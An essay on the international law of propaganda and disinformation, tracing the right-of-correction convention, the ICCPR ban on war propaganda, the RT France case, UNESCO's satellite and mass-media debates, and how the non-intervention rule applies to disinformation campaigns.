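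Suppose an Arvian news agency sends its story about Belmora's grain reserve to newspapers in a third country, Cordia, whose parliament will vote in a week on a loan to Belmora. Belmora and Cordia are parties to the convention, but Arvia need not be. Belmora sends its communiqué to Cordia's government the next day. If the government waits the full five days to release it, editors have about a day to print it before the vote, and they are free not to. If the government does nothing, the Secretary-General may not publicize the communiqué until after the vote.

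Belmora has secretly sold half the reserve, but its communiqué could claim it has sold none. Cordia would have to release the communiqué even if it believed the claim was false. The convention gives governments a right of reply, which helps readers only if the government is more truthful than the newspaper.

The original Arvian broadcast would probably fall outside the convention. The convention defines a news dispatch as material sent to newspapers, periodicals and broadcasters before publication, but Arvia's state radio transmitted directly to Belmoran listeners.

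The convention opened for signature on 31 March 1953 and needed six parties to come into force. It came into force on 24 August 1962, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the International Right of Correction* (1962). It has only 17 parties, including France but not the United States, Britain or Russia, so it does not bind the home governments of several of the largest news agencies.

No state is known to have used the procedure. One likely reason is that few states have joined. Another is that a government can already send a press release to foreign editors, who are free to ignore both press releases and communiqués.

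### Propaganda for war in the 1966 covenant

The Soviet Union lost the vote on criminal penalties in 1947 but kept campaigning for them. In 1950 the World Peace Congress in Warsaw, part of a movement with strong Soviet support, called on parliaments to outlaw propaganda for a new war. Richter writes in *Modern perception of "propaganda for war"* that eight socialist countries adopted "peace laws" in 1950 and 1951, and that governments mostly used these laws to block Western accounts of events and punish dissidents. The laws were useful for this because they defined war propaganda so broadly.

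States were drafting the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights during the same period. The UN Commission on Human Rights had sent the General Assembly an article about national, racial and religious hatred, and in 1961 the Assembly's Third Committee added the ban on "propaganda for war" that became Article 20(1).

Western opponents thought the phrase was vague and feared that it would help censors. American officials argued during the drafting that the best treatment for propaganda was the "freest possible flow of information" and self-discipline. The committee adopted the article by 52 votes to 19, with 12 abstentions. Most Western democracies voted against it, while the Soviet bloc and many newly independent states voted for it.

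In December 1966 the Assembly adopted the whole covenant unanimously, by 106 votes to none. States that had opposed Article 20 accepted it as part of a much larger treaty that they wanted, and many used reservations to avoid being bound by it when they ratified. Besides the United States and the five Nordic countries, Richter's incomplete list includes Belgium, Britain, Malta, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Switzerland.

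In its reservation, Denmark cited its 1961 vote against the ban. Britain reserved the right not to pass any further legislation, and the United States declared that the article did not authorise or require any restriction on speech that its constitution protects. Germany, also a democracy, made no reservation to the article, and its criminal code punishes public incitement to a crime of aggression.

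Many of the governments that most distrusted the ban joined the covenant but opted out of the ban, so there was less agreement on it than the covenant's wide membership suggests.

### What General Comment 11 settled

In General Comment 11, issued in 1983, the Human Rights Committee read the ban on propaganda for war more narrowly, tying it to aggression and breaches of the peace. The Committee considered the ban fully compatible with freedom of expression. It also told states that they needed a law declaring such propaganda contrary to public policy and setting a suitable penalty. The ban applies whether the propaganda's aims are inside the state or abroad. It does not cover advocacy of self-defence, or of peoples' right to self-determination and independence, in accordance with the UN Charter.

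The exception for self-defence is necessary, since a government under attack must be able to ask its citizens to fight. But it brings back the problem with Larson's argument, because a court cannot judge the speech until someone has decided whether the war is lawful. A broadcaster who says "we must strike before they do" may be committing an offence or discussing lawful defence, depending on whether the threatened attack is real and whether the law allows a state to strike first. The general comment doesn't specify who should decide these questions, and states did not agree on even a non-binding definition of aggression until 1974.

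It also leaves open how directly the speaker must call for war. Michael Kearney, who wrote a book on the article, considers this the main issue. According to Richter, Kearney thinks the term is "only as imprecise as states wish it to be". States have shown little wish to make it more precise. In 2016 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe tried to agree on a decision about propaganda for war and hatred, but failed, mostly because the United States and the Holy See objected.

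### Why incitement to genocide was easier

Courts have had more success with a related offence, incitement to genocide. The Genocide Convention of 1948 requires states to punish "direct and public incitement to commit genocide". It defines genocide as any of five listed acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The delegates who drafted it rejected a Soviet proposal to also cover propaganda that stirred up hatred between such groups.

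The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda applied the offence in 1998, when it convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a local mayor who had urged a crowd to unite against what he called the sole enemy. The judges examined the language and local context and found that listeners had understood the speech as a call to kill Tutsi.

In 2007 the tribunal's appeals judges used the word "direct" to limit the offence in the case of Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the radio station RTLM. They found that the station had spread ethnic hatred in the first months of 1994, but that prosecutors had proved direct incitement to genocide only in broadcasts made after the killing began on 6 April. They upheld Nahimana's conviction for incitement only on those later broadcasts.

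The judges could draw this line because the treaty had already defined the crime that the speaker was inciting, and because genocide is never lawful. Because some wars are lawful, a court applying the same method to propaganda for war would first have to decide whether the war was lawful.

Larson thought that the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders had already solved this problem by establishing that propaganda in aid of an aggressive war is itself an offence. His examples included Alfred Rosenberg, whom the judges convicted partly for spreading Nazi doctrine. But they also convicted Rosenberg of helping to plan the attack on Norway and of crimes in occupied eastern Europe, and they acquitted Hans Fritzsche, who had run the propaganda ministry's radio division. Nuremberg therefore supports a separate offence of war propaganda less strongly than Larson suggested.

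### The RT France judgment

The EU General Court faced a simpler version of the question in 2022, because the UN General Assembly had already called Russia's invasion of Ukraine an aggression. The court's Grand Chamber, a large panel for important cases, used the expedited procedure for the first time and ruled within five months of the ban, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 132/22* (2022).

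The judges looked at RT France's programmes from 24 to 27 February, the first days of the invasion. Guests had called the invasion "defensive" and "limited", and one had called it "a police operation". RT France replied that its journalists had challenged guests and speakers on its programmes had often described the invasion as military aggression. The court found that presenters had rarely challenged the pro-war guests and the opposing opinions were not enough to restore balance.

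The EU's member governments had imposed the ban under their foreign policy powers, not under Article 20(1). The EU General Court (2022) used the article to help interpret freedom of expression under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It reasoned that the covenant's drafters must have considered propaganda for war especially grave, because they gave it a separate paragraph. It also interpreted the word "any" to mean that the article prohibits support for an ongoing war as well as incitement to a future one.

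This last step is doubtful. "Any" means that no kind of propaganda for war is exempt, but it doesn't settle whether defending an existing war counts as propaganda for war.

The court could have found better support in resolution 110 (II), which condemns propaganda likely to "provoke or encourage" aggression. RT France could have encouraged an invasion that had already begun, though it could hardly have provoked it. The English text of the judgment omits the words "or encourage" when it quotes the resolution.

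The court also cited resolution 381 (V), but only because it reaffirmed the 1947 text. It did not discuss the resolution's passage condemning governments that isolate their people from outside news. RT France could have used that passage to argue that the ban was itself propaganda against peace, but the argument would have been weak because viewers in the EU still had many other sources of international news.

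More seriously, the court did not mention that several EU members had made reservations to this article, although it noted that Russia and all the EU's members were parties to the covenant. Richter's list includes six of these members. One of them, Belgium, was among the governments that urged the judges to take the covenant into account.

Other criticisms concern freedom of expression. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *RT France v. Council* summarises a commentary that criticised the court for relying on Article 20 without addressing Article 19 of the same treaty, which protects expression. The commentary also objected that a political body had imposed the ban, whereas an independent regulator had withdrawn the broadcaster's licence in the Moldovan case on which the court relied heavily. A post on the media law blog Inforrm (2022) pointed out how much the judges relied on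 the Council's "wide discretion" in finding that RT France could have foreseen the ban.

Irene Khan, the UN expert, also questioned that year whether the ban was necessary in a region where independent media and fact-checkers could challenge disinformation. The court had read "propaganda for war" broadly. Khan found that states and companies were confused about the term's scope, and she wanted a narrow reading that would protect protest and criticism.

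A later case shows that the EU can defend its ban without settling that disagreement. Three Dutch companies that called themselves neutral internet providers challenged the ban and lost in 2025. According to *EU Sanctions against Disinformation and War Propaganda* (Bogdanova, 2025), the court relied on the Council's broad discretion in foreign policy and on the limits that the EU's Charter allows on free expression.

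## Satellite broadcasting and the UNESCO media debate, 1972 to 1985

In the 1960s a government could easily keep out foreign television. Television signals do not carry far beyond the horizon, and signals from the early communications satellites were so weak that only a large ground station could receive them, so whoever ran the station chose what viewers saw. *Prior Consent* (Hagelin, 1981) points out that letters and telephone calls also entered a country through national gateways.

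A direct broadcast satellite is powerful enough to send programmes straight to small dishes on people's houses, without a ground station to relay them. It orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, in step with the Earth's rotation, so it appears stationary from the ground. One such satellite could cover 43 percent of the Earth's surface, according to Addis. A 1980 study for the Canadian government by McGill University's Centre for Research of Air and Space Law, *Analysis of the Legal Regime for the Establishment of Guiding Principles*, described home dishes three feet across that cost $200 to $300. The study noted that governments had some control over large antennas but might have none over these small dishes.

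Some governments feared propaganda, and others feared that foreign entertainment would overwhelm their own culture or make people want a standard of living they could not have. Democracies had such fears too, including Canada, which had already restricted American programmes. Its broadcasting law required the regulator to protect a service that was "predominantly Canadian in content and character".

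### The Soviet draft of 1972

In August 1972 the Soviet Union sent the United Nations a draft convention on satellite television. Merckel (1974), in *The Direct Broadcast Satellite*, quotes its main articles. A state could broadcast to another country by satellite only with that country's "express consent". The draft also treated six kinds of broadcast as illegal:

- those that harm international peace and security
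- those that interfere in conflicts inside a state
- those that encroach on human rights or human dignity
- those that promote violence, horror, pornography or drugs
- those that undermine a country's civilisation, culture, way of life, traditions or language
- those that misinform the public "on these or other matters"

The list took the form of a definition, but its items were no more specific than the word "propaganda". The last item covered false information on any subject.

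Under the consent rule, a government could refuse a foreign channel without showing that its programmes were false or hostile, so the rule did not need a definition of propaganda. If Arvia had broadcast its grain story by satellite, Belmora could have kept out the accurate version ("half the reserve") as easily as the inaccurate one.

The draft let a state use "the means at its disposal" against illegal broadcasts, including in outer space. Merckel called this a blank cheque for anything from jamming a signal to destroying the satellite. The provision resembled Spain's declaration on the 1936 broadcasting convention, except that Spain promised to try the treaty's own procedure first.

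The Assembly's First Committee debated the proposal in October. Yakov Malik, the Soviet delegate, said that without a treaty the technically strong would impose their ideas and way of life on everyone else, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1870th Meeting* (1972). Belgium and six other Western-aligned states wanted the outer space committee to draw up principles first and decide afterwards whether they belonged in a treaty. Malik replied that this would kill the convention. He reminded delegates that the UN had spent about twenty years each on a definition of aggression and the Convention on Freedom of Information without finishing either.

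The UN General Assembly's *Preparation of an International Convention on Principles Governing the Use by States* (1972) records that the Western wording passed by 30 votes to 27, with 44 abstentions. But the Western group's proposal to "balance" states' legitimate interests against the free flow of communications did not succeed. Brazil objected to weighing sovereignty against other interests, and the committee voted 80 to none to ensure free flow "on a basis of strict respect for the sovereign rights of States". The committee also endorsed a Saudi text recalling that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty applies resolution 110 (II), the 1947 condemnation of war propaganda, to outer space.

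In the full Assembly 102 states voted for the resolution on satellite television and seven abstained. The United States cast the only vote against.

### The American objection

Radio rules that both superpowers had accepted already gave states a limited right of consent. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, required a broadcaster to get another state's agreement before covering that state's territory by satellite, unless the spill-over was technically unavoidable. The US State Department's *Telegram 599 From the Mission to the United Nations* (1975) reports that an American delegate, Doyle, told Yuri Kolossov of the Soviet foreign ministry that the United States accepted this rule as long as states refused consent only because of technical interference. Refusals based on a programme's content would raise "serious internal constitutional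 problems", presumably because Washington would have to stop American broadcasters from broadcasting lawful speech. Doyle also thought that phrases like "political propaganda" were vague and sometimes impossible to define.

In public, Kolossov argued that sovereignty was an established principle of law and that the free flow of information was only a "political slogan". In private, he said that the Soviet Union planned its own domestic satellite television within five to seven years and feared a return to the radio practices of the 1950s and 1960s. He also said that jamming a satellite would be very expensive and very difficult. Without reliable jamming, the Soviet Union would need other states to promise not to broadcast.

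Merckel suspected that the United States had a commercial motive. It had invested heavily in Intelsat, the international consortium that ran most of the world's satellite communications, and its representative could cast up to 40 percent of the votes on Intelsat's governing board. New UN principles might have conflicted with Intelsat's policies. Merckel's suspicion is plausible, but the constitutional problem was also real.

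The technical rule that the Americans preferred also had gaps. According to the McGill study, it did not define "unavoidable" spill-over or distinguish accidental from deliberate spill-over. Even so, states found it easier to agree on frequencies than on programmes. *DBS Under FCC and International Regulation* (Georgetown Space Law Group, 1984) reports that a 1977 ITU conference assigned orbital positions and frequencies for satellite broadcasting to countries in advance, so that some would be left for those without satellites.

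America's allies only partly agreed with it. The Georgetown group placed the United States at the "radical edge" of the debate, because Canada, Britain and most of Western Europe took government regulation of broadcasting for granted. Canada and Sweden spent several years on a compromise based on consultation and agreements between the states concerned. By 1980 the talks had deadlocked over prior agreement.

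### Resolution 37/92

The outer space committee had worked by consensus since its creation, but in 1982 a group of mostly developing countries stopped waiting for consensus and put a text to the vote. The UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982), or resolution 37/92, says that a state planning an international satellite television service "shall without delay notify" the receiving states and promptly consult any that ask. The service may begin only after these steps and "on the basis of agreements and/or arrangements" that conform to ITU rules. States should bear international responsibility for broadcasts by anyone under their jurisdiction. Only ITU rules apply to unavoidable spill-over.

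This text no longer includes the list of six forbidden kinds of content or the right to take countermeasures. It does not contain the words "propaganda" or "consent".

The resolution's phrase about agreements could mean that the receiving state must consent to the service, or only that the two sides must settle frequencies. The UN General Assembly's *100th Plenary Meeting* (1982) records that even the resolution's supporters disagreed. Mexico said it had voted on the understanding that broadcasters must obtain prior agreement, and that nothing in the text contradicted this. Chile, one of the sponsors, regretted that the negotiators had failed to establish prior consent clearly. Turkey voted in favour because it understood the principles to be consistent with freedom of information.

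The Assembly adopted the resolution on 10 December 1982 by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan, Italy and Luxembourg were among those that voted against it. Canada and Sweden, whose compromise had shaped much of the negotiation, abstained. France and Australia also abstained, and both left the 1936 convention over the next three years.

Colombia's delegate defended the decision to vote, saying that after ten years of talks, consensus was turning into a veto for the great powers. Ecuador argued that freedom of information must include a choice, and that an audience saturated with satellite broadcasts could only switch off the set. France said it could have accepted the text, with a reservation that state responsibility did not extend to programme content, but it would not accept the procedure. It predicted that governments would pay less attention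 to a resolution adopted without consensus.

The French prediction was sound. Like any General Assembly resolution, this one depended on states choosing to follow it, and several of those best able to broadcast by satellite had just refused to endorse it. The Soviet Union and India, which had their own satellite programmes, voted in favour, but the states in the majority interpreted the text differently from one another. No convention followed, as Malik had warned. When foreign satellite channels spread in the 1990s, governments that disliked them often turned to domestic controls. Iran, for example, banned private dishes.

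### The Helsinki Final Act

During the satellite talks, 35 states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every European country, signed a broader agreement that also dealt with information. The Helsinki Final Act of 1 August 1975 was a political commitment without the force of a treaty. The Soviet government wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and Western governments wanted, among other things, easier movement of people and news.

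Most of the passages on information are practical. The signatories undertook to make foreign newspapers easier to obtain, to deal with journalists' visa applications within a reasonable time and not to expel correspondents for the legitimate pursuit of their work. They promised much less on radio, where they noted that broadcasting across borders had expanded and hoped this would continue, "so as to meet the interest of mutual understanding among peoples".

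Western governments, including Britain in its 1985 complaint about jamming, read this as a commitment to let broadcasts through. Soviet officials relied instead on the Act's promises of non-intervention in internal affairs and respect for each state's right to determine its own laws, and on its reference to a duty to refrain from propaganda for wars of aggression. In their view, the signatories had welcomed only broadcasts that served mutual understanding, and Radio Liberty, an American-funded station that broadcast to the Soviet Union in the country's own languages, was interference.

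Both readings had some basis in the text, and neither side had to accept a third party's ruling. The Western reading of the radio passage was more strained, because the passage only expressed a hope, which is a weak way to prohibit jamming. Soviet practice seems to have depended more on politics than on the wording. Moscow stopped jamming the BBC in 1973, before the Final Act, started again in August 1980 during the strikes in Poland, and stopped in 1987 under Mikhail Gorbachev.

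The provisions for journalists probably did more good, because they named particular acts. An expelled correspondent could point to a specific promise, although the two sides could still argue over what reporting was "legitimate".

### The Mass Media Declaration

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had issued its own declaration on satellite broadcasting in 1972. Merckel notes that it gave each country the right to decide the content of satellite programmes for its people but provided no way to settle disputes. That year the Soviet bloc also proposed a UNESCO declaration on the mass media as a whole.

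The draft that reached UNESCO's General Conference in Nairobi in 1976 set out principles "governing the use of the mass media" to strengthen peace and combat war propaganda, racism and apartheid. Article XII made states responsible for the "activities in the international sphere of all mass media under their jurisdiction".

This clause would have changed little for the Soviet government, which already controlled the newspapers and broadcasters it would have been responsible for. The American government did not control the *New York Times*, so it would have had to acquire the power to supervise the paper's foreign reporting in order to take responsibility for it. The 1936 convention had also covered independent stations, but these, unlike newspapers, needed a licence.

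Western delegations opposed the draft, and the conference postponed a decision for two years. UNESCO's director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, then oversaw negotiations on a new version, while the United States offered developing countries practical help with communications. The conference adopted the new version by acclamation in Paris on 28 November 1978.

UNESCO's 1978 Mass Media Declaration dropped the earlier draft's article on state responsibility. Its title now referred to the media's "contribution" to peace instead of "governing" their use, and replaced "war propaganda" with "incitement to war". The declaration called for "a free flow and a wider and better balanced dissemination of information", so Western governments could quote the words about free flow and developing countries the words about balance. It also said that journalists must have freedom to report and the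 fullest possible access to information.

UNESCO's 1978 Mass Media Declaration is not a treaty and imposes no specific obligations. Most of its sentences describe what the media can contribute or what is desirable. Article V, for example, says it is important to publish the views of people who think that reporting has seriously harmed their efforts for peace or human rights. This is close to the idea behind the 1952 right of correction, but the article does not provide for a communiqué, set a deadline or give anyone a duty to act.

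Removing the clause on state responsibility made the consensus possible but didn't settle the argument. Four years later the majority in the General Assembly put a similar clause into resolution 37/92, and France said it could accept that part of the text only with reservations.

### The news agencies and the new information order

Developing countries' own complaint was more about the supply of news than about hostile content. According to figures Addis cites from Mustapha Masmoudi, a Tunisian official and leading advocate of reform, four Western agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) produced and distributed 80 to 90 percent of the world's news. Only 20 to 30 percent of that news concerned developing countries, where three-quarters of humanity lived. A newspaper in one African country therefore often got its news about a neighbouring country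 from an agency in London or Paris, whose editors had chosen the stories mainly for Western readers. The supply of television programmes and advertising was similarly lopsided.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states outside the Cold War alliances, declared at its 1976 summit in Colombo that a new order in information was as vital as a new economic order. The proposal became known as the New World Information and Communication Order. Satellites made the proposal seem more urgent. A UNESCO commission, quoted in Jakhu's *Direct Broadcasting* (1981), held that fear of direct satellite broadcasting had "stimulated the demand for a balanced flow of information".

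That commission had sixteen members, including Masmoudi and the head of the Soviet news agency TASS. Its chairman was Seán MacBride, an Irish lawyer and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. Its 1980 report, *Many Voices, One World*, recommended stronger national news agencies, cheaper telecommunications and training for journalists in developing countries. The report criticised commercial concentration in the media, which annoyed the commission's American member, and called for an end to censorship. The commission opposed letting governments or an international body license journalists, the most sensitive question it faced, because whoever granted the licences could also withdraw them.

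The report did not define the new order, and suggested that it was better understood as a process than as a fixed set of arrangements. Later in 1980, UNESCO's conference in Belgrade listed principles on which the order could be based, including ending the harmful effects of media monopolies, freedom of the press, and a freedom for journalists that was "inseparable from responsibility". Governments could cite this list to justify either helping a struggling news agency or disciplining an independent newspaper. The conference also created a much less controversial programme to fund communications projects.

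Western news organisations thought the disciplinary use was more likely, because many of the governments calling for a new order controlled their own press. In 1981 a UNESCO meeting considered a plan to protect reporters on dangerous assignments. An international commission would issue identity cards and could withdraw them from journalists who broke professional rules. Later that year media organisations meeting at Talloires, in France, rejected any licensing of journalists and any international code of ethics. They argued that more reporters and better equipment would remedy the shortage of news from poor countries.

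Addis thought Americans were too quick to dismiss the whole demand as a Soviet tactic, and that the complaint about dependence was legitimate. This seems right, though the critics' fear was reasonable too. The figures on news agencies show a real imbalance, but not that governments would correct it fairly. Training and equipment address the imbalance without anyone having to judge content, as someone would under a general duty to provide "balanced" news.

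### The American and British departures

In December 1983 the United States gave notice that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 1984. The State Department said UNESCO had politicised almost every subject it dealt with, was hostile to the institutions of a free society, especially a free market and a free press, and kept increasing its budget. The United States paid about a quarter of that budget. Britain gave notice a year later and left at the end of 1985, complaining of politicised programmes and inefficient management.

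The media debate was therefore only one of several causes of the American withdrawal. UNESCO had never adopted a system for licensing journalists, and its 1983 conference had softened the new information order by calling it "an evolving and continuous process". To supporters of the order, the Americans were leaving over rules that did not exist. Opponents could reply that a process with no agreed limits might still lead to such rules.

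UNESCO largely abandoned the new order in 1989, when it adopted a communication strategy based on the free flow of information and practical assistance. Britain rejoined in 1997 and the United States in 2003.

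## Hostile propaganda and the rule against intervention

Governments that failed to agree on a treaty about propaganda could still argue that propaganda broke a rule they already accepted, the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. If that rule covers a broadcast urging foreigners to overthrow their government, governments can apply it without first defining propaganda.

### The older claim and a sceptic

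In November 1792 France's revolutionary assembly, the Convention, offered "fraternity and aid" to all peoples who wanted to recover their liberty. Britain protested that this encouraged revolt in every country, and in April 1793 the Convention declared that it would not interfere in the government of other peoples. The British prime minister, William Pitt, said France had retreated because such interference violated the law of nations, and Larson therefore treated the retreat as evidence of a working rule. The evidence is weaker than it looks because Britain and France were already at war by that April, and Van Dyke (1940), in *The Responsibility of States for International Propaganda*, cited a historian's "forceful case" that the dispute over propaganda had been an excuse for the war.

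Van Dyke asked whether a state must refrain from hostile propaganda itself, and separately whether it must try to stop private people from spreading it. States had sometimes promised by treaty to restrain private propaganda. In 1933 the Soviet Union promised the United States not to allow any organisation on its territory that aimed to overthrow the American political order. It had made similar agreements with most of its neighbours, who seem to have tacitly accepted that these did not cover the Comintern. Van Dyke doubted that the Soviet government could interpret its promise to the United States as excluding the Comintern too. He thought a government could sometimes publish its own hostile statements at home, but doubted that it could lawfully take official steps to bring them to a foreign people, except in reprisal.

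Whitton and Larson were more confident, writing in their book that few rules of international law "are more firmly established" than the duty not to spread subversive propaganda abroad in peacetime. Larson's argument about inciting aggressive war applied here too, since helping to overthrow a friendly government was unlawful even when war itself was lawful. In 1949 the General Assembly voted 53 to five to call on states to refrain from acts aimed at "fomenting civil strife" in other countries.

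Larson found offenders on every side. Fidel Castro had just asserted a right to help revolutions abroad. India had encouraged a rebellion in Portuguese Goa before taking over the territory. The United States proclaimed an annual Captive Nations Week, whose only purpose, as far as the American lawyer Quincy Wright could see, was to encourage revolt in communist countries.

The organisers of a 1966 symposium at Duke University wanted someone to argue for unlimited propaganda. In *International Propaganda and Minimum World Public Order*, O'Brien declined to do so because existing law clearly forbade some propaganda. But O'Brien doubted that the law made much difference. Everyone agreed that "dictatorial intervention" was unlawful, but lawyers had not managed to define it, and victims had few remedies other than political ones. States also broke the rule without thinking they were doing wrong,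 and sometimes believed they had a duty to intervene. For example, O'Brien wrote that a communist who predicted the collapse of Iran's government would consider the forecast as objective as one made by a psychiatrist.

This is a more serious objection than Larson's complaint that states lacked the will to obey, because customary law depends on states feeling bound by it. O'Brien advised studying how states had reacted to particular cases of propaganda, and persuading governments to restrain their own propaganda, before trying to write more definitions.

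### Three declarations

The General Assembly nevertheless kept writing. It adopted three declarations on intervention in sixteen years, and each dealt with propaganda differently.

| | 1965 | 1970 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 109 to none, with one abstention (Britain) | Adopted without a vote | 120 to 22, with six abstentions |
| Armed intervention and other interference | "Condemned" | "In violation of international law" | No right to intervene or interfere "in any form" |
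| Propaganda | Not mentioned | Only propaganda for wars of aggression, in the part on the use of force | "Any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" whose purpose is to intervene or interfere |
| False news | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | States have a right and duty to combat it |

During the drafting of the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention in the Domestic Affairs of States* (1965), eight states, including Australia, Israel, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, argued that a state could intervene through propaganda and radio broadcasts. The final text omits the word "propaganda" but forbids states to incite subversive or armed activities aimed at the violent overthrow of another government. It therefore covers some propaganda, which it identifies by the speaker's aim. A United Nations table of the votes shows almost universal support for that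 wording. The 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states repeated most of it and turned a condemnation into a statement of law.

When the UN General Assembly named "hostile propaganda" in a 1981 declaration, it no longer had consensus, and Western states cast most of the votes against. They had reason to dislike the propaganda clause, which covered even true propaganda that did not call for violence and required only an aim of "interfering", a weaker word than "intervening". A Western station that broadcast accurate reports about Soviet dissidents could fall under it if Moscow persuaded others that the purpose was to interfere. A separate clause against exploiting or distorting human rights issues as a means of interference made that accusation easier.

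The clause on false news went further, covering any false or distorted news "which can be interpreted as interference", without specifying who would decide this. Governments were expected to act only "within their constitutional prerogatives", a limit similar to the wording that had satisfied the United States in 1947. But the 1981 declaration also endorsed the new international information order, which Western news organisations were then resisting at UNESCO.

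The vote does not show how much the propaganda clause mattered, because a NATO member had enough reason to vote against the declaration even without that clause. The declaration also told states not to strengthen military blocs or create new alliances "in the context of great-Power confrontation", restricted the use of foreign aid as pressure, and upheld armed struggle against colonial rule.

A later vote suggests that dropping the word would not have restored agreement. In 1989 the Assembly declared that outside activities intended to sway a national election violated the principles of the UN Charter. The resolution passed by 113 votes to 23, with 11 abstentions.

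### The test in Nicaragua v. United States

In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled on American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Its judgment contains the definition of unlawful intervention that most lawyers still use, which has two parts:

1. The intervention must concern a matter that the other state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy.
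2. The intervening state must use "methods of coercion" to affect that decision.

The judges called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention and thought it was particularly obvious when a state used force or supported armed subversion. Arming and training the contras therefore counted as prohibited intervention, but the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not, even though an embargo puts heavy pressure on a government.

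The first part is rarely a problem in cases about disinformation, because few people doubt that it covers running elections and handling an epidemic. International law now touches almost every subject, so a state rarely has complete freedom over a matter, but the international lawyer Marko Milanovic argues that any discretion is enough.

The second part of the court's test, coercion, matters most for propaganda. A standard textbook by Lassa Oppenheim states that interference "pure and simple" is not intervention, whereas the 1981 declaration had tried to forbid both. Under the court's test, a broadcast that is hostile, false and meant to cause trouble does not break this rule if it does not coerce anyone.

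### Why a lie is hard to treat as coercion

Marco Roscini, another international lawyer, argues that false information may influence a state's decision but does not bend the will of whoever makes it. Similarly, a person who gives money to a swindler does so willingly, because of a false belief, unlike a person who hands it over at gunpoint.

Gary Corn, an American lawyer, replies that national legal systems punish deception because it undermines free will. This shows that deception can be a serious wrong, but not that it is coercion. Most legal systems also treat fraud and robbery as separate crimes.

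Experts have not been consistent on whether propaganda can break the rule against intervention. The first edition of the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, listed spreading false news to manipulate public opinion before an election as an example of prohibited intervention. The second edition distinguishes coercion from propaganda and persuasion, which only influence a state's voluntary choices, but it states elsewhere that propaganda designed to incite civil unrest would probably break the rule.

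Part of the difficulty is that lawyers use "coercion" for two different things. The first is extortion, in which one state threatens another to get what it wants. Disinformation can help with this, for example if a government backs a demand for territory with faked footage of missiles being prepared. The second is control, in which a state takes away another's ability to carry out its own choice. Milanovic and Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn manuals, say that a false announcement that a hospital has stopped accepting COVID-19 patients is coercive if it is designed to make a government's plan for the epidemic fail, and does.

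The hospital example is easier to classify than most propaganda. Suppose Arvia falsely announces that Belmora's election has moved to the following week. Belmorans who believe it will miss the vote, even if they wanted to vote. Arvia's story about the grain reserve leaves them able to vote and changes only whom they want to vote for.

Some scholars argue that the rule protects a state's people as well as its government, which would extend it to the grain story. Nicholas Tsagourias reasons that a people has a right to choose its own government, so a foreign state that manipulates how they decide takes over part of that choice. But ordinary diplomacy and foreign broadcasting also try to change people's minds. Supporters of the argument therefore emphasize concealment, since an audience that knows a message comes from a foreign government can discount it. On that view, Arvia's broadcast on its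 own state radio is less serious than the same story planted anonymously in a Belmoran newspaper.

### A false corruption campaign

In April 2024 Austria set out its views on international law in cyberspace, which appear in *National position of Austria (2024)* from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia. In one example, State A runs a large disinformation campaign about alleged corruption in State B's government to make B's people distrust it. The government eventually resigns, which causes a crisis. Austria concludes that the campaign violates the prohibition of intervention.

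A lawyer for State B could argue that choosing a government is the clearest example of a matter a state decides for itself. The ministers did not want to resign, and the public turned against them because of something State A had invented. If A also hid its role, B's people had no reason to suspect that a foreign government was steering their politics. On this argument, State A removed the government as surely as if it had paid for a coup.

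A lawyer for State A would answer that A made no demand or threat, and that B's ministers could have published their accounts, called an election or stayed in office. The lawyer would add that the people who pushed them out acted freely, even if they were wrong about the facts. The lawyer could also quote Austria's own definition, under which a state must seek to "compel" another to change its behaviour, whereas State A in the example intends only to "sow distrust".

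If the corruption stories had been true, the ministers would have faced the same pressure and might have resigned just as unwillingly, but few people would call it coercion to publish accurate reports of corruption. So if the campaign was unlawful, it must be because the stories were false. The disagreement therefore depends on whether deception can be coercion, which State B still has to show.

If the stories were false but the government survived, the campaign could still be unlawful. Most scholars think an attempt at coercion is enough, because the 1986 judgment refers to the methods a state uses and does not require them to succeed. The resignation in Austria's example would then matter mainly as evidence of the campaign's power. Henning Lahmann sensibly adds that a campaign nobody notices has no coercive effect and so does not break the rule.

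State A has the better argument in Austria's example as written, because the stated aim does not meet Austria's definition. State B's case would be much stronger with evidence that State A meant to force the government out.

Austria holds that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without amounting to intervention. If State B relied on this fallback, it would have to show that the campaign interfered with an inherently governmental function, but not that it was coercive. The fallback would not help against a state such as Britain, which does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations.

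### What states and scholars now accept

More than thirty national positions on international law in cyberspace existed by mid-2024, according to the legal website Just Security. Before Austria, only Costa Rica, Germany, New Zealand and Poland had accepted that disinformation could break the rule against intervention. (Iran had condemned "engineering the public opinions" before an election in 2020, but without using the word "disinformation".)

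These states set the limit in different places. Germany's example, which it compares to supporting insurgents, is disinformation that deliberately incites violent political upheaval and significantly impedes an election. Poland refers to wide-scale, targeted disinformation, especially when it results in civil unrest. In Austria's example nobody riots and no election is disrupted, so State A might have broken the rule in Austria's view but not in Germany's.

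Smulders proposes a "behaviour-centred" reading, which looks at how a state conducts a campaign as well as the harm the campaign does. A court would consider together the campaign's scale and intensity, the methods used to create and spread it, and the intent behind it. The target need not know that another state is coercing it. Since governments seldom admit their intent, Smulders suggests inferring it from circumstances, such as whether the stories match the foreign state's policy, whether they appear during a crisis and whether the state has tried to hide its involvement.

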